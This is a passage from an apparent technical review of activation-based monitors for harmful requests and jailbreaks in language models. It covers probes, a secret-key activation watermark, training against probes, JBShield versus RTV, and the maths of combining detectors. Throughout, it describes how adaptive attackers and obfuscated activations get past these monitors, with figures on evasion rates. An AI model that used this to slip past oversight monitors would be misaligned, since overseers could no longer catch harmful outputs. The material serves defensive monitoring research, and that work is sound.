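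More data can help with such gaps. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe was still improving when its training data reached about a million labeled passages. The probe also updates a running summary at every token, so its score can reflect earlier turns. With a threshold that flagged 5% of a harder set of harmless sessions, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, some of them about a million tokens long.

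*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activations at the mistyped token, though the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads only one token could therefore be sensitive to where the typo falls.

Prompts that switch between languages were harder still. Li and colleagues' probes for harmful requests averaged an AUROC of 0.503 on them, no better than guessing, and retraining with examples in ten languages left the average at 0.497. But probes from the later test transferred fairly well to 800 English requests from an unrelated collection, with AUROC between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

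### Attacks on the production probes

Kramár and colleagues also tested the same detectors on harmful requests that used publicly known jailbreaks and on harmful requests that a language model had disguised. They call the second kind of attack adaptive red teaming.

| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 2.4% | 43.4% |
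| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest single tokens | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Highest 10-token window | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Design found by automated search | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Better designs almost eliminated the problem with known jailbreaks but helped much less with the red-team prompts. The 10-token design, which the researchers selected for further experiments, missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and 42.5% of the red-team prompts. A developer who tested it only on public jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

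Even the higher figure probably understates the risk. Each red-team prompt came from a single attempt at disguise. The researchers had also tried refining prompts over several rounds, but that did not work significantly better than a single attempt. An attacker with more time, or with access to the probe's score, might find prompts that neither method produced.

The miss rate is partly due to where the thresholds were set. One variant missed only 3.9% of the red-team prompts, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless conversations about security, which is too many for any public service to use it at that setting.

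The replayed attacks on Beam gave a better result for the probe, although that attacker had no feedback from it. Alfano and colleagues found that adding the probe cut the number of harmful behaviors with at least one successful, unflagged attack from 77 to 16.

### Obfuscated activations

Obfuscated activations are activations that look harmless to a detector while the model behaves harmfully. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attacks reduced the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still succeeding 90% of the time. It also reports that evading detectors lowered the model's performance on a harder task, writing database code.

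This drop in performance gives defenders some protection even when a detector fails. If an attacker evades a probe but gets faulty code, the evasion rate overstates the attacker's gain. The protection would be most useful for difficult requests, where a developer has the most reason to worry about a capable model. But the evidence covers only one kind of coding task, and a 90% success rate on jailbreaks shows that evasion can leave much harmful behavior intact.

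Li and colleagues tested a more powerful kind of access, in which they changed the activations directly. They did this for ten of their indirectly trained detectors, across all four models. Changes no larger than a tenth of the activations' size reduced AUROC to between 0.000 and 0.002. A score near zero means that the detector ranked almost every harmful example below almost every harmless one, so the activations still contained the information needed to tell them apart.

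The result is less damaging than it looks. Six of the ten detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 before the attack, so they were already failing on the test examples. The researchers left the model's answers unchanged and did not check whether the altered activations would still produce them. The test shows that the scores are fragile, but it does not show evasion, which requires the harmful behavior to continue. A user who controls only the prompt could not make these changes directly. The researchers also did not attack the stronger probes from their later test.

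Replacing one probe with another at the same layer offered little protection. In six cases, the researchers had a second probe of a different design at that layer. The changes aimed only at the first probe lowered the second one's AUROC by 27 to 50 percentage points.

The size of the drop also depended on the strength of the test. An earlier version, which made fewer adjustments and covered more kinds of prompts, lowered AUROC by only 7.2 points on average, while the stronger version lowered it by 50.6. The earlier test alone would have made the detectors appear much harder to manipulate.

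### A detector with a secret key

An attacker with a copy of the model can train a close substitute for an ordinary probe, because the probe's direction comes from the model. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing a direction at random and training the model to use it.

The provider first uses a secret key to generate a random direction w at each of several layers. It then adjusts the model so that its activations h point toward w during harmful answers and away from w during harmless ones. The measure of alignment is the cosine:

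c = h·w / (|h| |w|)

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Training minimizes D − λc on harmful answers and D + λc on harmless ones. D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The D term discourages changes that would make the model less useful.

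To check a new answer, the provider averages the cosine over its tokens, giving later ones more weight, and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold set using harmless data. The method needs labeled training data. Because it judges the answer rather than the prompt, a provider that wants to block harmful answers has to hold each answer back until the check is complete.

An attacker who knows the method but not the key can build another watermarked model, but its direction will be different. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 activations, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. Evading the attacker's copy should therefore be only weak evidence of being able to evade the real detector.

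Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. They compared it with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers, and with two text monitors. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each detector missed. In the informed attack, the attacker could test prompts against a substitute for the detector: a separately trained probe, a related text monitor, or a watermark detector with a different key.

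| Detector | Uninformed attack | Informed attack | Worst result in any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a text monitor | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text monitor | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary trained probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The attacker's substitute probe raised the ordinary probe's miss rate from 75% to 93%. A substitute with the wrong key gave no such advantage. When the attacker's key matched the real one, the setup guaranteed complete evasion, so a leaked key would remove the protection.

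The 37% figure overstates the watermark's strength, because the same attack reached 68% without adapting to the detector. The researchers attribute the drop to poor transfer between keys, which would explain why adapting did not help but not why it made the attack worse. An attacker who knew about the watermark could still use the unadapted version. Judged by its worst result, the watermark improved on the best competing detector by 20 percentage points, from 88% to 68%.

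The researchers also considered an attacker who tests prompts against four detectors with different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 passed all four, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth. That is about the same rate as with one substitute, so the extra keys did not seem to help the attacker. With only 16 prompts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

In their threat model, the attacker has the original model, the method, unlimited computing power and unlimited queries to the deployed model, but cannot query the detector or see its decisions. This fits a provider that silently records suspicious answers for later review. If the provider instead blocks flagged answers, each block reveals a decision to the attacker, which is feedback that the tests excluded.

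The evaluation also assumes that the attacker loses if the first harmful answer is flagged. A provider might enforce this by closing the account. If the attacker could start again with a new account, and each attempt had an independent 37% chance of evasion, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 90%.

Unlike a standard probe, the watermark changes the model, and this slightly lowers its accuracy for ordinary users. Accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points on a programming benchmark, by 1.7 on grade-school mathematics, and by less or not at all on five other tests.

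### Training a model against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes to change a model's behavior during training. The researchers wanted to know whether this would remove harmful behavior or only hide it from the probes.

They started with two models that answered harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. If z is a token's probe score, with positive values meaning harmful, the penalty is:

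max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, while one with a score of −2 adds nothing. A second penalty kept the model close to its original behavior on harmless instructions.

The outcome depended on whether the probe changed during training. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the model kept giving harmful answers, and their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without removing the behavior, so these were obfuscated activations even though no attacker was involved.

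In the other version, the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model by running the same labeled examples through the altered model and adjusting the probe to separate them again. The probe's boundary therefore moved as the activations shifted, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, they measured how often Qwen3-14B avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer.

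Although the models improved on harmful requests, they explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Some answers were incoherent, and others changed the subject. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalizes harmful activations but does not specify what a good answer looks like.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the models to check whether they could still be monitored, and found that training against a probe had not erased the distinction it measured. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the models were trained. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

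These figures come from stored answers in existing collections. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not how well a probe would catch the harmful answers the models themselves still give. An AUROC below 0.90 can also mean low recall at the strict thresholds a public service needs.

Models trained with updated probes resisted some standard attacks better than the originals. They also kept nearly all their improvement after the researchers removed the refusal direction, which is the direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. The same procedure raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B model from 0.09 to 0.76. But the jailbreaks in these tests were not designed to evade the probes, and the researchers say the results cannot establish security against attacks that are.

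The method also assumes that the developer controls training and wants to remove the behavior. A dishonest supplier may want to keep it, and the results with fixed probes suggest that a supplier who knows the buyer's probe can train a harmful model to evade it. The buyer could train a new probe on the model it receives. New probes still detected harmfulness in models trained to evade a fixed probe, but nobody had trained those models to evade probes that a buyer might build later.

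## What happened when one study tested both kinds?

In a May 2026 study, Derya and Sunar attacked two internal detectors on Llama-3-8B with full knowledge of each. They evaded JBShield, which learns from labeled examples of known attacks, in about half of their attempts, and a training-free statistic of their own design in at most 7%. This is close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of detector, but these two differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of training.

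### How JBShield flags a jailbreak

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, start from the idea that a model recognizes the harm in a jailbreak but answers anyway, because something else in the prompt makes it more willing to comply. Their detector measures the two things separately:

1. It pairs 30 harmful requests with 30 harmless ones, subtracts the last-token activations within each pair, and keeps the main direction of the differences. This is the toxic direction.
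2. It does the same with 30 jailbreaks from one attack family and 30 undisguised harmful requests, which gives the jailbreak direction.
3. For a new prompt, it measures how closely the prompt's difference from the average harmless prompt lines up with the toxic direction, and how closely its difference from the average harmful request lines up with the jailbreak direction.
4. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

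For each direction, JBShield uses the layer that best separates the two groups of examples. It resembles a pair of mean-difference probes because no optimizer fits any weights. Strictly speaking, this means it involves no training, though it depends heavily on labels.

The two-part rule is meant to leave undisguised harmful requests to the model's own refusals and to let harmless role-play through. On Llama-3-8B, JBShield let through 793 of 850 prompts that presented harmless content in the style of a jailbreak, but on Mistral-7B it let through only 158.

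Each version of JBShield covers one attack family, so a defender who doesn't know which family to expect would have to run several versions at once, and their false alarms would add up. Nine detectors that each independently flagged 3% of harmless prompts would together flag about 24%. But examples from one family often help detect attacks from others. On Mistral-7B, recall on unfamiliar families usually stayed above 84%.

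The designers also tried three attacks adapted to JBShield. On Llama-3-8B, none of the 50 attempts with each attack succeeded.

### How Representation Trajectory Verification flags a jailbreak

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) builds on the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing this direction from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Derya and Sunar estimate the direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations for 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

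RTV then computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a prompt's activations at layers 18, 25 and 32 for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt.

On calibration prompts, these numbers form one cluster for harmless requests and another for openly harmful ones. RTV measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each cluster, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, which was about 4.7 in one run. A prompt at distance 12 from the harmless cluster and 3 from the harmful one would score 3 and pass, which the designers accept because they expect the model to refuse it. A prompt at distances 7 and 9 would score 7, and RTV would flag it.

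RTV therefore looks for prompts that resemble neither kind of ordinary request. It uses its labeled harmful requests both to find the refusal direction and to place the second cluster.

Reducing thousands of activations to 15 numbers also means that RTV needs less calibration data. With 20 or more prompts of each kind, it caught at least 97% of the prompts that had evaded JBShield. With only 10 of each, the estimated threshold rose to 11.0 and RTV missed about a fifth of them.

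### Results on nine known attacks

The table shows recall on nine families of jailbreak. RTV scored 50 prompts from each.

| Attack family | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared online | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| SAA | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler | 99% | 100% |
| Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

JBShield averaged 95% and RTV 90%. RTV did slightly better on five attack families without having seen examples of them, but the gaps were larger where it did worse. Its worst result was 58% recall on PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, natural text with activations close to those of harmless requests. That test used only 50 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 72%.

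The two columns are not strictly comparable. The JBShield figures are identical to those its designers published in 2025, so the detectors probably did not score the same prompts. Their false positive rates also differed. JBShield's published scores imply a rate of about 2% in the PAIR test, while RTV's threshold allowed 5%. RTV's 5% also counts openly harmful requests among the prompts that should pass. In one run, RTV flagged 7% of harmless test prompts and 3% of harmful ones. So JBShield had both higher recall and fewer false alarms on PAIR.

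### Results against an informed attacker

In the informed tests, the attacker had the model's weights and each detector's calibration results and thresholds, but could change only the prompt's text.

| Defense | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield's detector | Five main tests | 40.6% to 53.4% |
| JBShield's detector | Recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind | 43.6% to 64.1% |
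| JBShield with its correction of activations | Five main tests | 23.5% to 30.7% |
| RTV | Two attacks designed for it | 4% and 7% |

JBShield's correction step adjusts a suspicious prompt's activations to push the model toward a safe answer. It helped, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked. Recalibrating with more examples did not reliably help, and the highest success rate came with 40 examples of each kind.

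The JBShield percentages exclude prompts for which the attacker's search found no candidate. In the strongest main test, the search produced 88 candidates from 100 harmful requests, and 47 succeeded. Over all 100 requests, the comparison is therefore 47% against 7%, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

At a 5% false positive rate, RTV flagged all 164 of the prompts that beat JBShield. At 1%, a more realistic rate for a busy service, its recall fell to 81%. The researchers did not test the informed attacks on RTV at that rate, but more of them would presumably evade detection.

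Derya and Sunar also report that attacking RTV took 13 times as many search steps as attacking JBShield. The averages were 515 steps for RTV and 40 for JBShield, with a limit of 600 per prompt. But the JBShield average seems to leave out the 12 failed searches, which alone would raise it to at least 72 if each used all 600 steps. Including them on that assumption gives about 107 steps per request, so an attempt on RTV took about five times as many steps. The gap per success is wider, at roughly 7,350 steps for RTV and 230 for JBShield.

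The 7% figure is probably not RTV's worst case. In the tests by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, AutoDAN succeeded 62% of the time against an undefended Llama-3-8B, and RTV misses 28% of AutoDAN prompts. If successful prompts are as easy to detect as the others, about 17% of AutoDAN attempts would succeed undetected. This is a rough estimate from two sets of prompts, but it suggests that an older attack, designed without knowledge of RTV, could do better than the two designed to evade it. RTV would still have a clear advantage over JBShield.

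### Does evading RTV conflict with the attack's own goal?

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV resists evasion because the attacker's two goals conflict at layer 18. To get a harmful answer, the attacker has to weaken the model's refusal, which changes the prompt's alignment with the refusal direction. But the attacker also has to keep that alignment within the range of an ordinary request to evade RTV. Theory suggests that this kind of conflict should help a defender.

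It isn't obvious that they do. The model answers harmless requests, so their profile should show little sign of refusal. An attack that made a harmful request look more like a harmless one at that layer could serve both goals.

Inconsistent signs in the paper make the argument harder to check. The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, so harmful prompts should have higher values along it, but the plots show positive values for harmless prompts and negative values for harmful ones. If the plots use a flipped direction, a positive value means less refusal, and the conflict at layer 18 disappears. The signs in the formulas for the informed attacks also contradict the text. These could be misprints, but if the code contained the same error, the attacks were badly aimed and the 7% figure is too low. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

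The outcomes don't clearly support a conflict between evasion and compliance either. The attacks made the model comply about 95% of the time, and all 11 prompts that evaded RTV across both attacks produced a harmful answer. The researchers reasonably conclude that evasion was the hard part. But if evasion made compliance less likely, some of those 11 prompts should have failed to get an answer, although 11 is a small sample.

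Another of their explanations fits the evidence better, which is that an attacker using text has poor control over several layers at once. The prompts that evaded JBShield had values near zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 they had moved toward the harmful cluster. Neither harmless nor openly harmful prompts showed this change.

Other research gives further reason to doubt that refusal is firmly tied to RTV's 15 numbers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions whose combinations all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as hate speech or requests beyond a model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. An attack might therefore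 weaken refusal in a way that RTV barely measures. However, removing the safety-related direction suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, so a single direction may approximate refusal well in the cases RTV is meant to catch.

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks reduce a model's refusal signal without changing its internal judgment that the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that RTV protects. RTV's calibration contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so it cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. This matters because RTV passes anything that resembles an openly harmful request, on the assumption that the model will refuse it.

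### What else differed between the detectors

JBShield's toxic direction and RTV's refusal direction both come from subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones at the last token, so the two directions would probably be similar at the same layer. The detectors differ mostly in how they use these directions.

| Feature | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One for each direction | Three |
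| Tokens | The last | The last five |
| Labeled data | Harmless requests, harmful requests and attacks | Harmless and harmful requests |
| Decision rule | Flags if both scores are high | Flags if the prompt is far from both clusters |
| False positive rate | Varies by attack family | About 5% |
| Who designed the defense | Another research group | The researchers who attacked it |

The decision rule may explain much of the result. JBShield passes a prompt if either score is below its threshold, so an attacker has to lower only one score. In the main tests, the toxic score fell below its threshold for nearly every prompt, but the jailbreak score, which uses a direction learned from attack examples, stayed above its threshold for all of them. A rule that flagged a prompt when either score was above its threshold would have caught every one, so the failure of JBShield's rule doesn't show that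 the learned directions were useless. Nobody has attacked that alternative rule, though, so attackers might be able to evade it too, and it could raise more false alarms.

Reading several layers could also have helped RTV, as it did when Min and colleagues compared two versions of the same statistic. With layer 18 alone, RTV caught 97.6% of the prompts that had evaded JBShield, and with all three layers it caught 100%. But those prompts were not designed to evade RTV, and the researchers did not run an informed attack on the single-layer version, so the tests don't show whether the extra layers made RTV harder to evade.

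One of the detectors Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked was HiddenDetect, which also measures similarity to refusal and needs no trained classifier. It caught 4% of informed attacks on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B. HiddenDetect flags only prompts that look too much like a refusal, so making the model comply also lowers the score. RTV flags prompts that depart from ordinary profiles in any direction, so making the model comply does not automatically lower its score. A trained classifier that read only the last layer also missed most of these attacks, catching 28% on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B.

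Being training-free doesn't by itself make a detector reliable. On Llama-3-8B, the safe-data detector of Chen and colleagues missed every jailbreak in a test that didn't target it. JBShield also doesn't represent all detectors that use labels. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a prompt-injection probe trained on one layer of Qwen3-4B. Against an attacker with full access, its recall fell from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false positive rate. That is a serious loss, but the probe still caught nearly half the attacks. The model and the type of attack were different, so the figure is only a rough reference point.

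The amount of effort behind each attack also matters. Derya and Sunar developed three attacks on JBShield. The first ignored the detector and succeeded 1% to 6% of the time. The second accounted for the detector and succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, depending on its settings. If they had stopped early, JBShield might have looked about as strong as RTV does now. They tried two attacks on RTV and chose one setting in a trial on 20 prompts.

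JBShield's history is a reason for caution about RTV. JBShield's designers reported no successful adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B, but an outside team later succeeded about half the time. So far, RTV has faced only its own designers' attacks, on one model. They did not test attackers who can set embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input, to values that match no real text. Earlier work used this kind of access to defeat Mahalanobis distances computed from raw activations, and RTV's designers leave open whether RTV would do better.

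### A comparison that would isolate training

A controlled experiment would give every detector the same 15 numbers and change one part of the decision rule at a time. The table shows one possible sequence of changes.

| Detector | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Distance from the harmless cluster | Starting point |
| Smaller of the distances to the harmless and harmful clusters (RTV) | Adds a cluster of harmful requests |
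| RTV, but also flagging prompts close to a cluster of known attacks | Adds attack examples |
| Covariance-adjusted mean difference between attacks and other prompts | Replaces the enclosed regions with a flat boundary |
| Logistic probe on the same examples | Adds an optimizer |

Only the last step tests training in the strict sense. The step that adds attack examples tests the value of labels, and the next step tests the argument for drawing a boundary around ordinary behavior. The experimenters could then repeat the sequence with one layer and one token to measure how much the readings from other layers and tokens contribute.

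All the detectors would need the same false positive rate, preferably 1% or lower, measured on new harmless prompts that include sensitive but legitimate questions. Each should face the same number of attack designs, with the same search budget and tuning effort. Ideally, the attackers would have no stake in any of the detectors. They should count every attempt, including failed searches, and judge each detector by its worst result across informed and older attacks.

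The test would also need more prompts. With 100 attempts, a measured success rate of 7% is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 7% from one of 15%, the experimenters would need about 240 independent attempts on each detector, for each model they wanted to draw conclusions about.

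## When should two different detectors beat one?

A second detector helps when it catches harmful inputs that the first misses and doesn't add too many false alarms. A trained probe and a training-free statistic are a promising pair because they respond to different things. But the usual estimate of a pair's benefit assumes a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker can search for inputs that both detectors miss.

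### How often both detectors miss

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that two detectors miss. For each harmful input, let M₁ be 1 if the first detector misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ the same way for the second. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average over harmful inputs is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of M₁M₂ minus p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation, ρ, times their standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Setting these two expressions equal gives:

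joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose each detector misses 20% of harmful inputs. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of harmful inputs get past both detectors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. At a correlation of 1, the joint miss rate is 20%, and the second detector adds nothing. At −0.25, the best possible case, the detectors never miss the same input.

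A low correlation cannot make up for a poor detector. If the second detector misses 50% of harmful inputs and its correlation with the first is only 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A second detector that misses 20% with a correlation of 0.5 gives the same joint miss rate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. Replacing the models' text answers with probes on their activations reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the p₁p₂ term, because the probes were more accurate than the text answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

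Joint misses are also hard to measure, because a harmful input that passes both detectors triggers no alert. A developer therefore has to estimate ρ from labeled harmful examples, which may not resemble future attacks.

### How two detectors share a false-positive budget

If a service flags an input whenever either detector fires, its false positive rate is the sum of the two detectors' rates minus any overlap. If each detector flags 1% of harmless inputs, the pair flags 2% if they never flag the same input, 1.99% if they are independent, and 1% if they always agree. On 100,000 harmless requests, the second detector could add as many as 1,000 false alarms.

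Requiring both detectors to fire reduces false alarms but misses more harmful inputs. Independent detectors would then flag 0.01% of harmless inputs, or 10 in 100,000. But they would catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of harmful inputs and miss 36%, compared with 20% for either detector alone. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), flagging on either alarm helps when the detectors miss different inputs, and requiring both helps when they raise false alarms on different inputs.

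Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* shows that adding a weak test to a strong one can increase the number of errors. His example has two independent identity tests, one with error rates of 1% and the other with error rates of 0.1%. The stronger test alone makes 200 errors in 200,000 checks. Combining the tests produces 1,100 errors, whether a person has to pass both tests or only one. The designer has to change the weaker test's threshold to benefit from combining them.

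A fair comparison therefore holds the pair to the same total false positive rate as the single detector. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmless and harmful inputs, and each misses 20% of harmful inputs at a 1% false positive rate. If either detector can flag an input, the designer must set each one's false positive rate to 0.5% to keep the pair's total near 1%. Each then misses about 28%. The pair misses about 8% if the misses are independent, but about 18% if the correlation between misses is 0.5. Above a correlation of about 0.62, the pair misses more than a single detector at a 1% false positive rate.

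The value of a second detector also depends on which harmless inputs it flags. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, but a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a miss.

With false alarms weighted ten times as heavily as misses, a single detector in the original example has a weighted error of 10 × 1 + 20 = 30. Flagging when either of two detectors fires, without tightening them, gives 10 × 1.99 + 4 = 23.9 if their misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5 while the false alarms stay independent, the weighted error is 31.9, so the single detector is better. A training-free statistic may be especially likely to add the heavily weighted false alarms, because it flags anything unusual, whether or not it concerns security.

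### What an attacker must defeat

The rule for combining two detectors also determines how much an attacker has to do.

| Rule | What the attacker must do | Effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either fires | Get one input past both detectors | They rise, at most to the sum of the two rates |
| Flag only if both fire | Get past one detector | They fall to the smaller rate or below |
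| Average the scores | Bring the average below one threshold | The designer sets the rate for the pair |
| Escalate from a cheap detector to a costly one | Get past the cheap one, or score in its uncertain range and get past the costly one | They fall if the costly detector clears the cheap one's false alarms |

The rule that works best on old attacks may not be the best against an informed attacker. In the next table, the bell curves are the same as before, the two detectors' scores are independent, and the thresholds are adjusted so that each rule flags about 1% of harmless inputs. The last column shows the results when an attack makes one detector score harmful inputs like harmless ones without changing the other's score.

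| Rule | Missed, known attacks | Missed, one detector defeated |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 99% if it is the one defeated, otherwise 20% |
| Either fires | 8% | 28% |
| Both fire | 6% | 90% |
| Average score | 2% | 53% |

Averaging the two scores does best on known attacks because it uses the strength of both scores rather than just two yes-or-no decisions. Requiring both detectors to flag an input also does well, because each can use a much looser threshold that flags 10% of harmless inputs. But this rule fails once an attacker evades either detector, as does JBShield's rule. Flagging an input when either detector flags it does worst of the three on known attacks but best when one detector fails.

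Tests of identity checks support averaging when no attacker has adapted to the combination. NIST compared eight ways of combining face and fingerprint scores, and found that using one face score and one fingerprint score cut wrongful rejections by 64% to 85% at a fixed rate of false acceptances. Two of the best methods were logistic regression and multiplying likelihood ratios, which measure how much more common a score is among genuine users than among impostors. For harm detection, both methods would require examples of harmful inputs, so combining a statistic with a probe this way would make the statistic more dependent on labels.

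Averaging raw scores can also fail when one detector is a linear probe and the other is a Mahalanobis distance, because a very low probe score could cancel a distance high enough to raise an alarm. The probe's score has no lower bound as activations move toward the harmless side, while the distance cannot fall below zero. Setting a minimum for the probe's score would limit this cancellation.

### Escalating to a costlier detector

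Alfano and colleagues note that developers often pair a probe with a language model because probes alone tend to be less accurate. Kramár and colleagues define such a system with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and asks the language model about the rest.

A second detector can save human reviewers a lot of work. In the earlier example of 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises alarms that are correct only 7% of the time. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates checks every alarm, 64 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain, and 86% of the alarms are correct.

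The benefit of a second detector also depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. *Agentic Security* (2026), which studies language models that look for security flaws in software, warns that two stages built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. At the extreme, the second stage corrects none of the first stage's errors and only adds latency.

A better second stage also cannot catch an attack that never reaches it. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which uses a language model to check a vulnerability scanner's reports, points out that the whole system's recall cannot exceed the scanner's. Similarly, when a probe is followed by a language model, an attacker whose input scores below the probe's lower threshold doesn't have to evade the language model.

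Lowering that threshold makes evasion harder but sends more traffic to the model that uses more compute. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for text classifiers, where escalating more inputs takes more compute but reduces misses. On four of its datasets, tripling the width of the uncertain range changed F1, a combined measure of recall and precision, by only a few thousandths. A developer could reasonably choose the narrower range based on that result, but the wider range might help much more against an attacker who aims for scores just below the narrower one.

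### Why a probe and a statistic might miss different inputs

A probe tends to miss harmful inputs unlike its labeled examples, while a statistic tends to miss harmful inputs that produce ordinary-looking activations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, only the statistic flagged (1, 1) and only the probe flagged (2.5, 0). A service that flagged an input when either detector fired would have caught both points but still passed (1, 0.1).

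Detectors with different designs can still have correlated misses, because some attacks may be hard for both. Suppose both detectors catch the easy half of all harmful inputs, and each independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each detector misses 20% overall, but both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent across all harmful inputs. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, and it arises only because the same inputs are hard for both.

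If the detectors instead have opposite weaknesses, each could miss 40% of the half that the other handles perfectly. Each would still miss 20% overall, but they would never miss the same input. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend aiming for this arrangement, with each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. They also caution that engineers can rarely justify assuming that failures are independent. In experiments, separately written versions of the same software had strongly correlated failures, although using several versions still improved reliability on average.

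A probe and a statistic that read the same layer both miss attacks whose activations are close to those of a typical harmless prompt. Reading different layers, or adding a monitor that reads the text, might make the detectors less likely to miss the same attacks. A developer has to test the combination to find out, because two detectors with different formulas can still depend on the same feature of known attacks.

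### When the attacker searches for joint misses

The joint miss rate depends on the collection of inputs used to measure it. The formula still holds when an attacker adapts, but the values of p₁, p₂ and ρ measured on old attacks no longer apply. An attacker who knows both detectors can design inputs to evade both, which may raise all three values.

Even an attacker who only repeats old methods benefits from trying again. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89% when 20% of attempts get past the defense, 72% when 12% do, and 34% when 4% do. If one detector misses 20% of attempts, adding a second, independent detector with the same miss rate would raise the average number of attempts needed from 5 to 25.

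This benefit can disappear once an attacker gets past both detectors. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. If a particular way of writing prompts evades both detectors, the attacker can reuse it, and the low joint miss rate on other prompts offers no protection.

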